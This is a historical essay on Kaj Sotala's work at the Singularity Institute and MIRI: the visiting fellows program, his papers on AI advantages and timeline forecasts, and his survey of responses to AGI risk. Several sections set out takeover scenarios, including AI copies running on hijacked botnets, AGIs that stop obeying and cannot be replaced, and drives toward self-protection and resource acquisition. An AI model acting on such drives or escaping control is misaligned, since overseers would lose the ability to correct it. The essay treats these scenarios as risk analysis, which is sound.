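# Kaj Sotala's work at the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2010 to 2016

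## The Singularity Institute and its visiting fellows, 2009 to 2011

Kaj Sotala is a Finnish writer and researcher who has written mainly about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2010 and 2016 he held three different posts at the same Californian non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. This was early in his career: Sotala, in *Academic Papers*, dates his master's thesis in computer science at the University of Helsinki to 2015, after three of his journal papers had already come out. His posts were:

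- visiting fellow, from early April 2010
- full-time research fellow, from September 2012
- "past MIRI researcher" by July 2013, so no longer on the staff
- research associate, in February 2016

The institute used three titles that people often confuse. A visiting fellow was a volunteer who lived and worked at the institute's house in the San Francisco Bay Area, usually for a week to three months. A research fellow was a salaried staff researcher. A research associate was an outsider without a salary. The institute set up its research associates program in 2011 and supported the associates' work in smaller ways, for example by paying for travel to conferences where they presented relevant papers. When a reader asked whether associates got enough support to do research full time, the institute said they did not, because it lacked the money. The program was appealing because it brought in some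 extra research at almost no cost.

The institute's central worry was what it called an intelligence explosion. An AI that was good enough at designing AI could improve itself, then use its new abilities to improve itself again, and end up far beyond human ability. Its effect on people would then depend on its goals. The institute called a highly capable AI "Friendly AI" if its goals were good for people and stayed that way, and its long-term plan was to see one built before anybody built an unfriendly one. In a February 2011 interview, staff told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they were still laying the groundwork for such a project, which might one day cost several million dollars a year.

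Karnofsky's notes also describe how the staff divided the work. Some did theory, and one of their main questions was how to build a system that can keep modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas published in academia, wherever they might fit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Michael Vassar, who led the organisation, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to sort out confusing literatures, such as that on diet and nutrition, partly to show that people can be skilled at making sense of the world. The institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which made a slight profit. Sotala's papers belong with the effort to publish in academia, which he joined through the least formal part of the organisation.

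### The program and the people it sought

The Visiting Fellows program started in June 2009, when 15 readers of Less Wrong, a community blog on rationality that Yudkowsky had founded, moved into a big house in Santa Clara for the summer. That December Anna Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, opened the program to newcomers on a rolling basis. (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time.)

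Salamon's list of current projects included research on decision theory and on anthropic inference, which is reasoning about what follows from the fact that one exists as an observer. Fellows could also help plan a popular book, improve the Less Wrong wiki, make videos about AI risk, or edit The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors entered their own probabilities for future events and saw what followed from them. Last, Salamon wanted conference and journal papers that would "seed academic literatures" on how fast an AI might take off, the economics of AI software engineering, what kinds of goal systems can easily arise, and how many of those would be foreign to human values. The institute was asking volunteers for such papers four months before Sotala arrived, and he went on to write papers of this sort.

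Salamon's core requirements were that a person be capable, seriously aspire to rationality and care about reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. An earlier appeal, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, had set almost the same three conditions. Other qualities were a bonus, such as management experience, brilliance at mathematics, a legal background, a record of getting papers published, or simply being different from the typical Less Wrong reader. Salamon worried about losing people to modesty. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she wrote of capable people who had never got in touch.

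Comments on the Less Wrong version, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, suggest that she had a real problem to fix. An older document by Yudkowsky described the near-superhuman programmers he would need for a Friendly AI team, and several readers said it had left them thinking that the institute had no use for anyone else except as a donor. Yudkowsky replied that the document needed updating and that Salamon and Vassar could work with a wider range of people than he could.

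The institute paid for room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but Salamon offered no other stipend. Each fellow cost roughly $1,000 a month. One commenter pointed out that a month off work without pay would be hard to manage, and the terms must have favoured students and people between jobs. But a software developer from Sweden used his vacation to spend five weeks at the house in 2009, where he worked on the Summit's website, on The Uncertain Future and on papers with Shulman and another researcher, Nick Tarleton.

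### Sotala's stay in 2010

Sotala arrived in early April 2010 and kept an online travel diary under the user name xuenay. In *Travel diary, days 38-47*, he interviewed Mike Blume, a long-standing fellow who had left a doctorate in experimental physics to work on existential risk. Sotala's main comment on daily life was that it had very little structure, and fellows were basically free to do whatever they wanted. He said that he and some others had had a bit of difficulty adapting, though he had "grown to prefer it this way". The institute's call for summer 2010 asked especially for people who could walk into an unstructured environment and create useful projects for themselves and others.

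By the time of the interview, the fellows had begun using a points system to bring some order to this. Blume, who had not used it himself, said it let people pick their own projects while giving them heuristics about which ones would be most valuable. The points seem to have let the institute show fellows what it most wanted done without assigning the work.

Some of Sotala's work was not on any project list. According to his diary, Yudkowsky came to the house one Monday looking for help with his rationality book. Yudkowsky had written the original material as blog posts, with readers responding all the time, and he found the book very slow going without that feedback. He wanted to see whether having people watch him write would help. It helped somewhat, and he asked Sotala to come to his place that Wednesday. Yudkowsky beat his previous record for words written in a day, so Sotala came back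 on Friday and agreed to two more sessions the following week. Sotala was not sure why Yudkowsky had picked him. The arrangement was unusual because Yudkowsky had no part in running the program. A visitor who met Sotala during a two-week stay at the house doubted that Yudkowsky even knew of the visit.

In the interview, Blume compared the house to a university, a comparison he took from Vassar. He thought its primary purpose was to make people more capable, more rational, and more aware that existential risks are a very hard problem. He described the institute's strategies as different ways of delegating that problem. Yudkowsky hoped to delegate it to a smarter being that people would create. Through the fellows program, the institute would delegate it to a large, connected community of capable people who would keep working on it and think of new solutions. Blume judged that the program did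 well at starting such a community, but less well at developing specific techniques for making its members disciplined and productive.

His own record fits that account. He had helped with the mathematical modelling for one paper, concluded that others were much more productive at writing papers, and moved on to running the house's computer network. When Sotala spoke to him, he was interning at another supporter's startup and looking for a software job so that his salary could pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

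Another fellow, a self-described outsider to AI who stayed for a month that summer, described a similar experience. He called the institute a startup think tank, with little funding and few permanent staff, and he spent much of his time on whatever needed doing that day. He taught someone to program in C, helped write a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofread other people's drafts and helped prepare the Summit. He also wrote a rough draft of a paper that applied Goodhart's law to AI. The law comes from economics and holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. For example, if central bankers see a strong correlation between inflation and unemployment and manipulate inflation to reduce unemployment, the correlation disappears. His draft argued that AIs face a version of this problem, and that it gets worse as they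 grow more powerful. He enjoyed the month a great deal, but the rough draft was his only academic output, whereas Sotala left with a finished conference paper.

### Two conference talks on AI safety

In July 2009, before he came to the institute, Sotala gave a talk at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona. The conference had a track on the technological singularity, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Call for Papers*. The title of Sotala's talk listed three factors that lead people to misjudge how safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be: "evolved altruism, ethical complexity, anthropomorphic trust". AGI is a system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks.

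The next meeting in the series took place in Munich in October 2010, and the institute's role in it is clearer. In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Shulman urged Less Wrong readers to submit to the meeting's singularity track. He argued that good papers would help make the field legitimate and so reduce existential risk, while poor ones might do the opposite. He offered to discuss drafts and said the institute might pay for travel. Extended abstracts were due on 7 May, about a month into Sotala's stay.

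Sotala presented *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010) there. The paper starts from the observation that writers on the singularity talked a lot about "superintelligence", an intelligence vastly greater than a human's, but often didn't explain how a machine would achieve it. Sotala sorted the possible routes into four kinds of advantage that an AI might have over people.

The first advantage is hardware, and Sotala tried to estimate how large it might be. He assumed the brain performs about 10¹¹ operations per second. A full software emulation of a brain, with all the biological detail, would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵, an amount of computing that forecasters expected to cost $1 million at some point between 2019 and 2044. Most of that computing would go into simulating biology. If researchers studied an emulation and then found more efficient algorithms that did the same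 thinking, they could use the spare capacity to run them faster, and an AI might suddenly think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds. This speed-up of around a hundred million depends heavily on the low figure for the brain. With an estimate a thousand times higher, the same thinking would take a little over two hours. Sotala also considered the objection that computers were gaining power mainly by doing more things in parallel, which does not help with tasks that have to go step by step. He answered that the brain is itself highly parallel, so general intelligence probably parallelises well.

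The other three advantages have less to do with raw speed. An AI could be free of the biases that psychologists have documented in human reasoning, or could rewrite its own algorithms to remove them, and each improvement might make the next one easier. It could also copy itself and run the copies as a closely coordinated society on bought or stolen hardware. Sotala pointed to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, which by one estimate reached 350,000 machines. Finally, people would be bad at understanding an AI, because they tend to model other minds as human even when explicitly told not to. This last point seems to be a new application of the "anthropomorphic trust" in the Barcelona title.

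He concluded that an AI could become close to impossible for humanity to control, and that it could be dangerous without being hostile, since it might need resources that people were using. His argument supports the possibility of such advantages better than it establishes whether or when they would arrive. Sotala conceded that the first AIs might have worse limitations than people do, and that a chain of self-improvements "might or might not" take off. Still, the paper provided the catalogue Salamon had asked for in her project list, and it presented the institute's main worry to academic philosophers in five pages. The institute later reissued the paper with "MIRI Visiting Fellow" under his name, although it did not become MIRI until more than two years after the conference.

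### GiveWell's interview and the end of the program

The most useful outside view of the program's worth comes from Karnofsky, because he accepted much of the institute's reasoning. In a June post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

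According to the interview of February 2011, the fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's total spending of around $500,000. The notes are inconsistent about what the fellows received. In one sentence, all of them receive room, board and $1,500 a month. Two sentences later, only Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk and Jasen Murray, who ran the program, receive the $1,500, and the others receive just room and board. The second version fits the total better, since ten stipends of $1,500 would have used up the whole $15,000 before rent and food. The institute reviewed the notes before publication but left most of the financial figures unchanged, on the understanding that they were rough estimates.

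Staff told Karnofsky that the program had almost paid for itself in donations. They gave no breakdown, so the claim is hard to check, but it is plausible. Blume was looking for a job that would let him support interns, and the Swedish developer had returned to the house that winter, found work in the Bay Area and planned to donate some of his pay. If former fellows donated much, the program worked partly as fundraising, and its cost is a poor measure of what the institute was paying for research.

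Karnofsky objected to the institute's lack of impressive achievements. He had seen few decisive answers to its arguments, but that might only mean that the people best placed to answer were ignoring them. He could, however, judge from outside whether the staff had rare ability, which he thought should enable them to produce something that many had tried and few had managed. He saw few patents, publications or commercially viable inventions, and the publications were in philosophy, which he considered of questionable relevance. Sotala's Munich paper, a short piece for a conference on computing and philosophy, would hardly have changed his mind by that standard.

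The staff largely accepted the criticism. They said that they had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky dropped a programming language he was designing because he decided it was the wrong problem, and that they were now challenging themselves partly by trying to publish in traditional academic journals. They disagreed with Karnofsky about patents and products. They argued that general insights into how to build AGI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so publishing them might directly undermine the institute's mission. Karnofsky thought that they could safely prove themselves in benign areas such as speech recognition or translation. If work on how to build AGI had to stay private, the institute's journal papers would mostly have to cover theory or the subjects Sotala wrote about, which were risks, forecasts and possible responses.

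The institute's push to publish may not have been firm until then. In the discussion under the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Yudkowsky had said that writing up his mathematics for publication was a lower priority than the rationality book. A commenter objected that his plans depended on donors, most of whom were not experts in AI or decision theory and had little besides academic status to judge by. Karnofsky made much the same complaint a year later. In 2010 the institute had also tried to raise money for specific academic papers, but most donors preferred to give to general funds, and the papers came late. One of the institute's researchers later admitted that it had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on the papers, through the fellows program or otherwise.

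Some people had told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify the institute's project. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", an argument that justifies acting on any probability, however small, by imagining a large enough payoff. The institute's staff said they rejected it too. Yet Blume told Sotala that he had joined after Salamon put a similar-looking argument to him: when billions of lives are at stake, a person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of tipping the result does as much good, on average, as a person who is sure to save millions. Rejecting the first argument is compatible with accepting Salamon's, since one in a thousand is far from infinitesimal. But someone still has to show that the chance is that high, and Karnofsky thought no one had.

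The program was nearly over by the time of the interview. Its last fellows were trying to model friendliness, revising a theory called updateless decision theory, and thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilisations. Murray wrote in comments on the notes that this version of the program would end in March 2011. The institute announced a Rationality Boot Camp to replace it, with ten weeks of training from the first week of June to mid-August.

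## Papers on digital minds and on AI predictions, 2012 to 2014

In August 2011, six months after Karnofsky objected to the Singularity Institute's lack of impressive achievements, its staff made research papers a top priority. In their *Strategic Plan* (2011), they argued that publishing more would advance the mission directly and make the organisation more credible, which would help it raise money and work with talented researchers. They wanted estimates of the prospects for AGI and detailed models of how an intelligence explosion might happen. They planned to hire two more full-time researchers if yearly fundraising grew by $500,000.

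Between 2000 and 2011, the institute's research fellows and associates published five peer-reviewed works, four of them by Yudkowsky. They expected to publish eight in 2012 alone. Academic publishing was slow, and four of those eight had not come out by the end of the year, but four others had, so the total was still eight. Research fellows wrote four of the eight published papers, and Sotala was an author of three of those four. This count slightly overstates the salaried staff's output, because two of Sotala's three papers came out before the institute hired him.

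It did so in September 2012, along with Alex Altair. Altair worked at the Berkeley headquarters on making Friendly AI research more mathematically rigorous, while Sotala stayed in Helsinki and, according to the institute's *September 2012 Newsletter*, was developing "several papers on AI risk strategy". He was drafting one of them, a long survey of proposed responses to AGI risk, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

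### What a digital mind could do that people cannot

Two of the 2012 papers appeared in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, in a special issue on mind uploading. In the first, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala expanded the catalogue from his Munich talk. A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, such as an AGI or an upload (a human mind moved into software). Sotala was interested in how much "optimization power" such minds could gather, meaning their general ability to achieve their goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence. He saw a danger that digital minds would end up with more of it than humanity has, and with very different goals.

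Speed is the simplest advantage. A mind that ran 10% faster than an equally skilled rival would gain more than a month of thinking time every year. If digital researchers used that time to design faster computers and then moved onto them, each generation of hardware might arrive sooner than the last, until some limit, such as the time needed to build the machines, slowed progress.

Adding processors does not always add speed. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, then n processors make it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. A program that is 95% parallel runs just under 20 times faster on 1,000 processors, and adding more can never get it past 20. Sotala answered that a mind could use the extra processors to consider more things at once, as if it had a larger working memory. He cited the correlation between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across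 species, which is rather indirect evidence for a claim about software.

Self-improvement could matter more than hardware. A mind with access to its own code could make thousands of copies of itself, try a different change in each, test them for a long time and delete the failures. To show how much algorithms can improve performance, Sotala cited a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. But this was one well-defined problem, and human programmers made the improvements, so the figure is weak evidence of how far a general intelligence could improve itself.

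A digital mind might also design new mental modules, parts that specialise in one kind of information. Human vision recognises a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light. Yudkowsky had imagined a "codic cortex" that would similarly perceive two differently written programs as the same piece of code. A mind could also edit its motivation to remove boredom and fatigue. Sotala warned that this might lead to "wireheading", where a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. An upload distressed by the deaths of its friends might give itself the delusion that they were alive, and then no longer want to be cured.

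Copying is the advantage Sotala quantified. Raising an American child takes about two decades and more than $200,000, whereas copying a digital mind takes only hardware. He calculated that a mind could run 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked a botnet as large as the one in his Munich talk, each computer was a hundred times faster than a personal computer of 2012, and each copy needed 10¹³ operations per second. The result depends mostly on the assumed processing requirement. The botnet would supply roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, too few to run even one upload by his lowest estimate, 10¹⁸.

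Copies might also cooperate unusually well. The economist Mancur Olson had shown that large groups of self-interested people struggle to achieve even shared goals, because each person gains by leaving the work to others. Copies that had a single goal and didn't object to being deleted as long as other copies survived would not have this problem. A copy that learned a skill might also pass it to the rest as a ready-made module. Uploads, however, might cooperate no better than people do now, in which case cheap copying could push their wages down to the cost of the hardware.

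Sotala acknowledged that much of his argument assumes that hardware will keep improving and that minds are easy to modify. Better cooperation, better communication, shared skills, new modules, freedom from bias and the use of parallel hardware all depend to some degree on the second assumption. A mind might find ways to improve itself quickly if general intelligence comes down to a compact theory, like relativity, but progress could be hard and slow if it is a collection of special tricks. The list of advantages is therefore weaker than it looks, because many of them would fail together if minds proved hard to modify.

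He also answered James Bach, who had argued that corporations and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them only somewhat more so. Sotala replied that organisations cannot design new mental modules, that they become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups often capture them. More measured than in his Munich talk, he concluded that the scenario of an AI becoming superintelligent within hours or weeks had possibly received too much attention, since digital minds that developed over decades could also be dangerous. They might stay weak for years until a breakthrough in hardware or software suddenly made them much stronger.

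### Joining brains

The companion paper, *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), described how artificial connections might join two or more human brains. Harri Valpola was a computer scientist at Aalto University, near Helsinki.

The process could start with an "exocortex", a prosthesis that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other. Over time it would take over some of the work of the cortex. Links between people could then grow in stages. At first they would just communicate better. Later they might copy and share memories without merging permanently. In the extreme case two minds would become one, which the paper compares to a split-brain operation in reverse. (In that operation surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of the brain, usually to treat severe epilepsy.)

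Surgeons had implanted some cortical prostheses by 2012. Sotala and Valpola thought that existing connections were probably several orders of magnitude too small to join minds, but that the remaining work was to scale up and improve current techniques. This seems optimistic, because their scenario requires the brain to treat an implant as part of itself, and an implant can be useful without that happening.

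The exocortex might also be the easiest route to uploading, since a person's personality could move onto it gradually as the biological brain aged. If a machine instead scans a brain and runs a copy, the original person may still be there, so the copy naturally seems to be someone else. This familiar puzzle about personal identity changes with an exocortex, because there is no second person and no obvious moment when the first one ends. The move might also stay incomplete if the device were too small or could not replace the deeper parts of the brain.

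Merging is harder to describe, because two people become one mind with about as good a claim to be one of them as the other. If people shared memories, even without merging, remembering an event would no longer be good evidence that it had happened to them. Sotala and Valpola returned to the subject in a 2015 conference talk, *Coalescing minds and personal identity*. Sotala also connected merging to AI risk in the *Advantages* paper, where he suggested that uploads might join their minds to make a group of copies more united.

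### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The third paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), was a study of other people's forecasts. Sotala wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The Singularity Institute paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950, and they found 257. The definition of a prediction was broad enough to include philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Ninety-five of the predictions gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

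Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts do best on repetitive tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of AI does it once or a few times and may wait decades to find out. Forecasts also tend to be better for "grind", work that needs only effort and money, than for work that needs new insights. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example. AI might need several insights that nobody could yet name.

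To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong turned each into a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year.
- For a survey of experts, he used the median answer.
- If the prediction was about partial AI or superintelligence, he used its date without adjustment.

The rules required some judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reworking of the data, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. (AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI.)

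The pair then tested two popular theories. One was the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Sotala ran this test by assuming that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older, and subtracting the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012) and the comments below it describe the method.

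For example, a hypothetical researcher born in 1950 might have predicted in 1995 that AI would arrive between 2020 and 2035. The midpoint, rounded down, is 2027. Her expected year of death is 2030, so her score is −3, meaning she predicted AI three years before her expected death. Sotala looked for scores within five years of zero, so her prediction would count in favour of the law. A prediction of 2060 would score +30 and count against it.

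Sotala's first version used one prediction per person. Only 6 of the 37 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's death, and they ranged from 41 years before it to 184 years after. The published paper used 55 predictions, and 12 of them (22%) fell within five years.

One weakness of the test is that a 50-year-old who says "30 years" will score zero, whatever the reason for the prediction. A better check is whether older people predict shorter waits, as the law implies. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted time to AI in its cleaned set of 65 predictions.

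The other theory was that forecasters always place AI about 20 years away, near enough to be exciting but far enough off that they will have retired before anyone can check. The predictions fit this theory better. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which the paper treats as weak evidence that forecasters prefer that distance. The remaining dates were widely scattered, with gaps of fifty years common and seven predictions beyond 2100.

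Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts and non-experts seemed to give nearly the same spread of waiting times for AI, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts in the 16-to-25-year range. They found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest. They concluded that experts seemed to add nothing on this question, and that everyone should be much less certain about when AI would arrive.

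### The error in the expert column

Armstrong put the data online in August 2012 and, in *AI timeline prediction data*, invited readers to make their own estimates. Almost four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for the column that separated experts from non-experts and could not find one. The spreadsheet had eight columns for prediction methods, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that someone had read "expert authority" as meaning that the person making the prediction was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the supposed non-experts.

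The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who argued from a model went into the other group. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both. Brad Darrach, who had written about AI for *Life* magazine, counted as an expert, but the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. The paper's comparison was closer to one between predictions with stated reasons and predictions without them. In a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) explained that he had coded the data one way and its meaning was later misunderstood. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that he and Armstrong had shared the data that exposed it.

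Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

In the cleaned data for 2000 onwards, the median date from AGI researchers was 2033 and the median from other AI researchers was 2051. The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Even so, the claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable no longer holds, and neither does the paper's broader claim that no category of predictors stands out. The new figures show that experts' answers differ from other people's, but not that experts are more accurate.

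MIRI later placed a warning above its summary of the paper in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*: "The findings in this paper are based on a dataset error." The warning is too broad, because two of the results do not depend on the faulty column. The lifetime test used only dates and ages, and the finding that over a third of predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead used all 95 predictions without dividing them into groups.

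Sotala wrote in his list of papers that the overall conclusion, that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines, "remains mostly unaffected". He relied on three remaining lines of evidence. The psychological research on expertise is unaffected because it never used the spreadsheet. Experts also still disagree widely, although the original graph of their disagreement used the wrong labels. In the new grouping, about a quarter of AI researchers' predictions put AI 10 to 25 years away, and almost as many put it more than 75 years away. Forecasts also remain unstable. Eli Lifland (2026) recounts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that in 2018 his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had a median date of 2070 for AGI, and that seven years later Kokotajlo co-wrote a scenario in which it arrives in 2027.

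Sotala's remaining point was that many past predictions had proved false, which was true. But the paper used these failures to argue that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors, because the two sets looked alike. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. A prediction made in 1995 could have failed by 2012 only if it had put AI within 17 years, so the failed predictions are mostly those that expected AI soon. If they still look like the whole set, recent predictions must differ from older ones. When AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found them similar, which gives Sotala's point some support. His defence of the advice to be very uncertain about dates holds, but the paper lost its most striking result.

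### Five famous predictions

The flawed comparison also appears in a longer article, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). The journal accepted it in April 2013 and published it online a year later, two years before Grace found the mistake. The article mainly added five case studies, which do not depend on the expert column.

In two of the case studies, credentials were a poor guide to the accuracy of predictions. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, came from some of the best-qualified people alive, who had a sensible plan and experience of building computers. They expected significant progress in one summer on problems that took decades. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI and wrote rudely about the field, but in 1965 he correctly foresaw that computers would struggle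 with ambiguity and context. He went too far when he suggested that digital computers were near their limit. A third case study was about testable claims derived from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could converse in Chinese without understanding it.

The case study of Kurzweil is the most quantitative. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements taken from his 1999 forecasts for 2009, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. Of their 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true". The article describes this as impressive for forecasts that were often quite specific, but Kurzweil had credited himself with 102 out of 108 in one assessment and 127 out of 147 in another. It concludes that his model of steady exponential growth in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgement.

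The last case was a paper by Steve Omohundro arguing that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal. Sotala and his co-authors found his argument stronger as a warning about what could happen than as a claim about what would happen.

A co-author, evidently Sotala, commented under Armstrong's Less Wrong announcement of the article that he was listed as an author mostly because he had helped classify the predictions, and that he had done little of the writing. Armstrong replied that he remembered many useful conversations about the data.

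## The survey of responses to AGI risk with Roman Yampolskiy, 2012 to 2015

Sotala's survey of responses to AGI risk took more than two years to go from public draft to journal publication. He wrote the draft, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2012), with Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. It went up on Less Wrong in November 2012, and Sotala described it as the biggest thing he had worked on for several months. The three wanted to describe every major proposal for dealing with the risk and comment on each from roughly the institute's point of view. They had never come across anyone who knew all of the proposals, and they hadn't known all of them themselves before they started.

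Readers had one week to comment. Sotala then hid the draft, in case future publishers objected to an early version circulating. The authors hoped to publish in a sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of academic essays, but MIRI released the survey as a technical report in July 2013, after Sotala had left the staff. The report had 82 pages and more than 250 references. In *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013), MIRI counted it among six new research papers so far that year.

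*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, the journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), no longer lists Muehlhauser as an author but thanks him for "extensive assistance". In a post on his website, also titled *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala wrote that he had done "the vast majority" of the work himself and was prouder of it than of any other paper he had written so far.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, founded and runs a cybersecurity laboratory there. The survey expands on one of his earlier papers and covers several of his own ideas. He seems to have worked with the institute from outside. Before it changed its name, the institute published *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Fox, one of its research associates. His University of Louisville biography, *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, lists him as a visiting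 fellow of the institute and a research advisor for MIRI. A bepress list of his posts and awards, *roman yampolskiy*, dates a visiting fellowship to 2015, after the survey had appeared.

The journal version originated in a meeting that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences held on 17 March 2014. The programme, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), lists Yampolskiy among the lecturers. He and Sotala submitted the survey to the Academy's journal, *Physica Scripta*, in April, and it appeared online in December.

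The survey seems to have changed little in substance. The new abstract defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. In a footnote, Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that they had no time to properly consider Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out after they had written the paper. They still gave supercomputer speeds as of November 2012. In May 2015 they published a correction to part of the reference list.

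### The argument that AGI may be a catastrophe

Sotala and Yampolskiy began with an economic argument. Companies and armies replace people with machines when the machines are cheaper, faster or better, and an AGI could learn new jobs without an expensive redesign. People would therefore hand over more and more decisions to AGIs. Eventually they would find it very hard to replace the AGIs, even if the AGIs stopped obeying them. This could happen without a sudden leap in intelligence.

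A leap was also possible if hardware improved faster than AI software, because there might then be enough cheap computing power to run thousands or millions of AGIs soon after somebody built the first one. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited two estimates of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed about 10¹⁶, although the units are not strictly comparable. (Even the lower estimate is a thousand times the figure in Sotala's Munich talk.) AGIs might also take either of the routes in Sotala's *Advantages* paper, faster hardware or self-improvement.

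Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that slow progress at first could be misleading. If AGIs do part of the work of developing better AGIs, and their part takes almost no time, then cutting the human share from all of the work to half only doubles the speed. Cutting it from half to 1% gives a much larger further speedup. They put this second gain at ninety-nine times, but it is at most 50 times.

Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources meant that powerful AGIs could be dangerous unless their goals matched people's. Giving an AGI the right goals is hard because human values are complex. A machine that maximised the satisfaction of people's preferences might alter their brains to make those preferences easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky had argued that values are also fragile, so leaving out even one could ruin the result. An AGI whose goals left out novelty might fill the solar system with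 minds that repeat one very pleasant experience forever.

Any solution has to make nearly all AGIs safe or stop the rest from doing much harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy used this requirement to criticise many of the proposals, including several that they liked.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdicts depend most on the premise that human values are fragile, which is also the hardest premise to check. It came largely from people at the institute. If an AGI could get human values slightly wrong and still leave people a good future, several of the approaches they ranked low would look much better.

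### What society could do

Some writers thought no response was necessary. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that a person could ignore the problem only if they were confident of at least one of four claims: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that nobody can do useful work on it yet, or that it would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. They rejected all four. Against the first, they argued that experts disagree so widely about dates that nobody should be sure AGI is far away, a point also made in Sotala's study with Armstrong. They also pointed out that people study asteroid impacts, although even a pessimistic estimate puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening one at about 0.1% per century.

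The economist Robin Hanson proposed controlling AGIs through law and trade. If AGIs respected property rights, people could live on their accumulated wealth, much as retired people do now. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied with an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which they could have kept their jobs no longer covered their feed. They added that AGIs might find it more profitable to replace people than to trade with them, and that enforcing laws against very powerful AGIs would itself require safe AGIs. They concluded that it was better to work on making AGIs safe in the first place.

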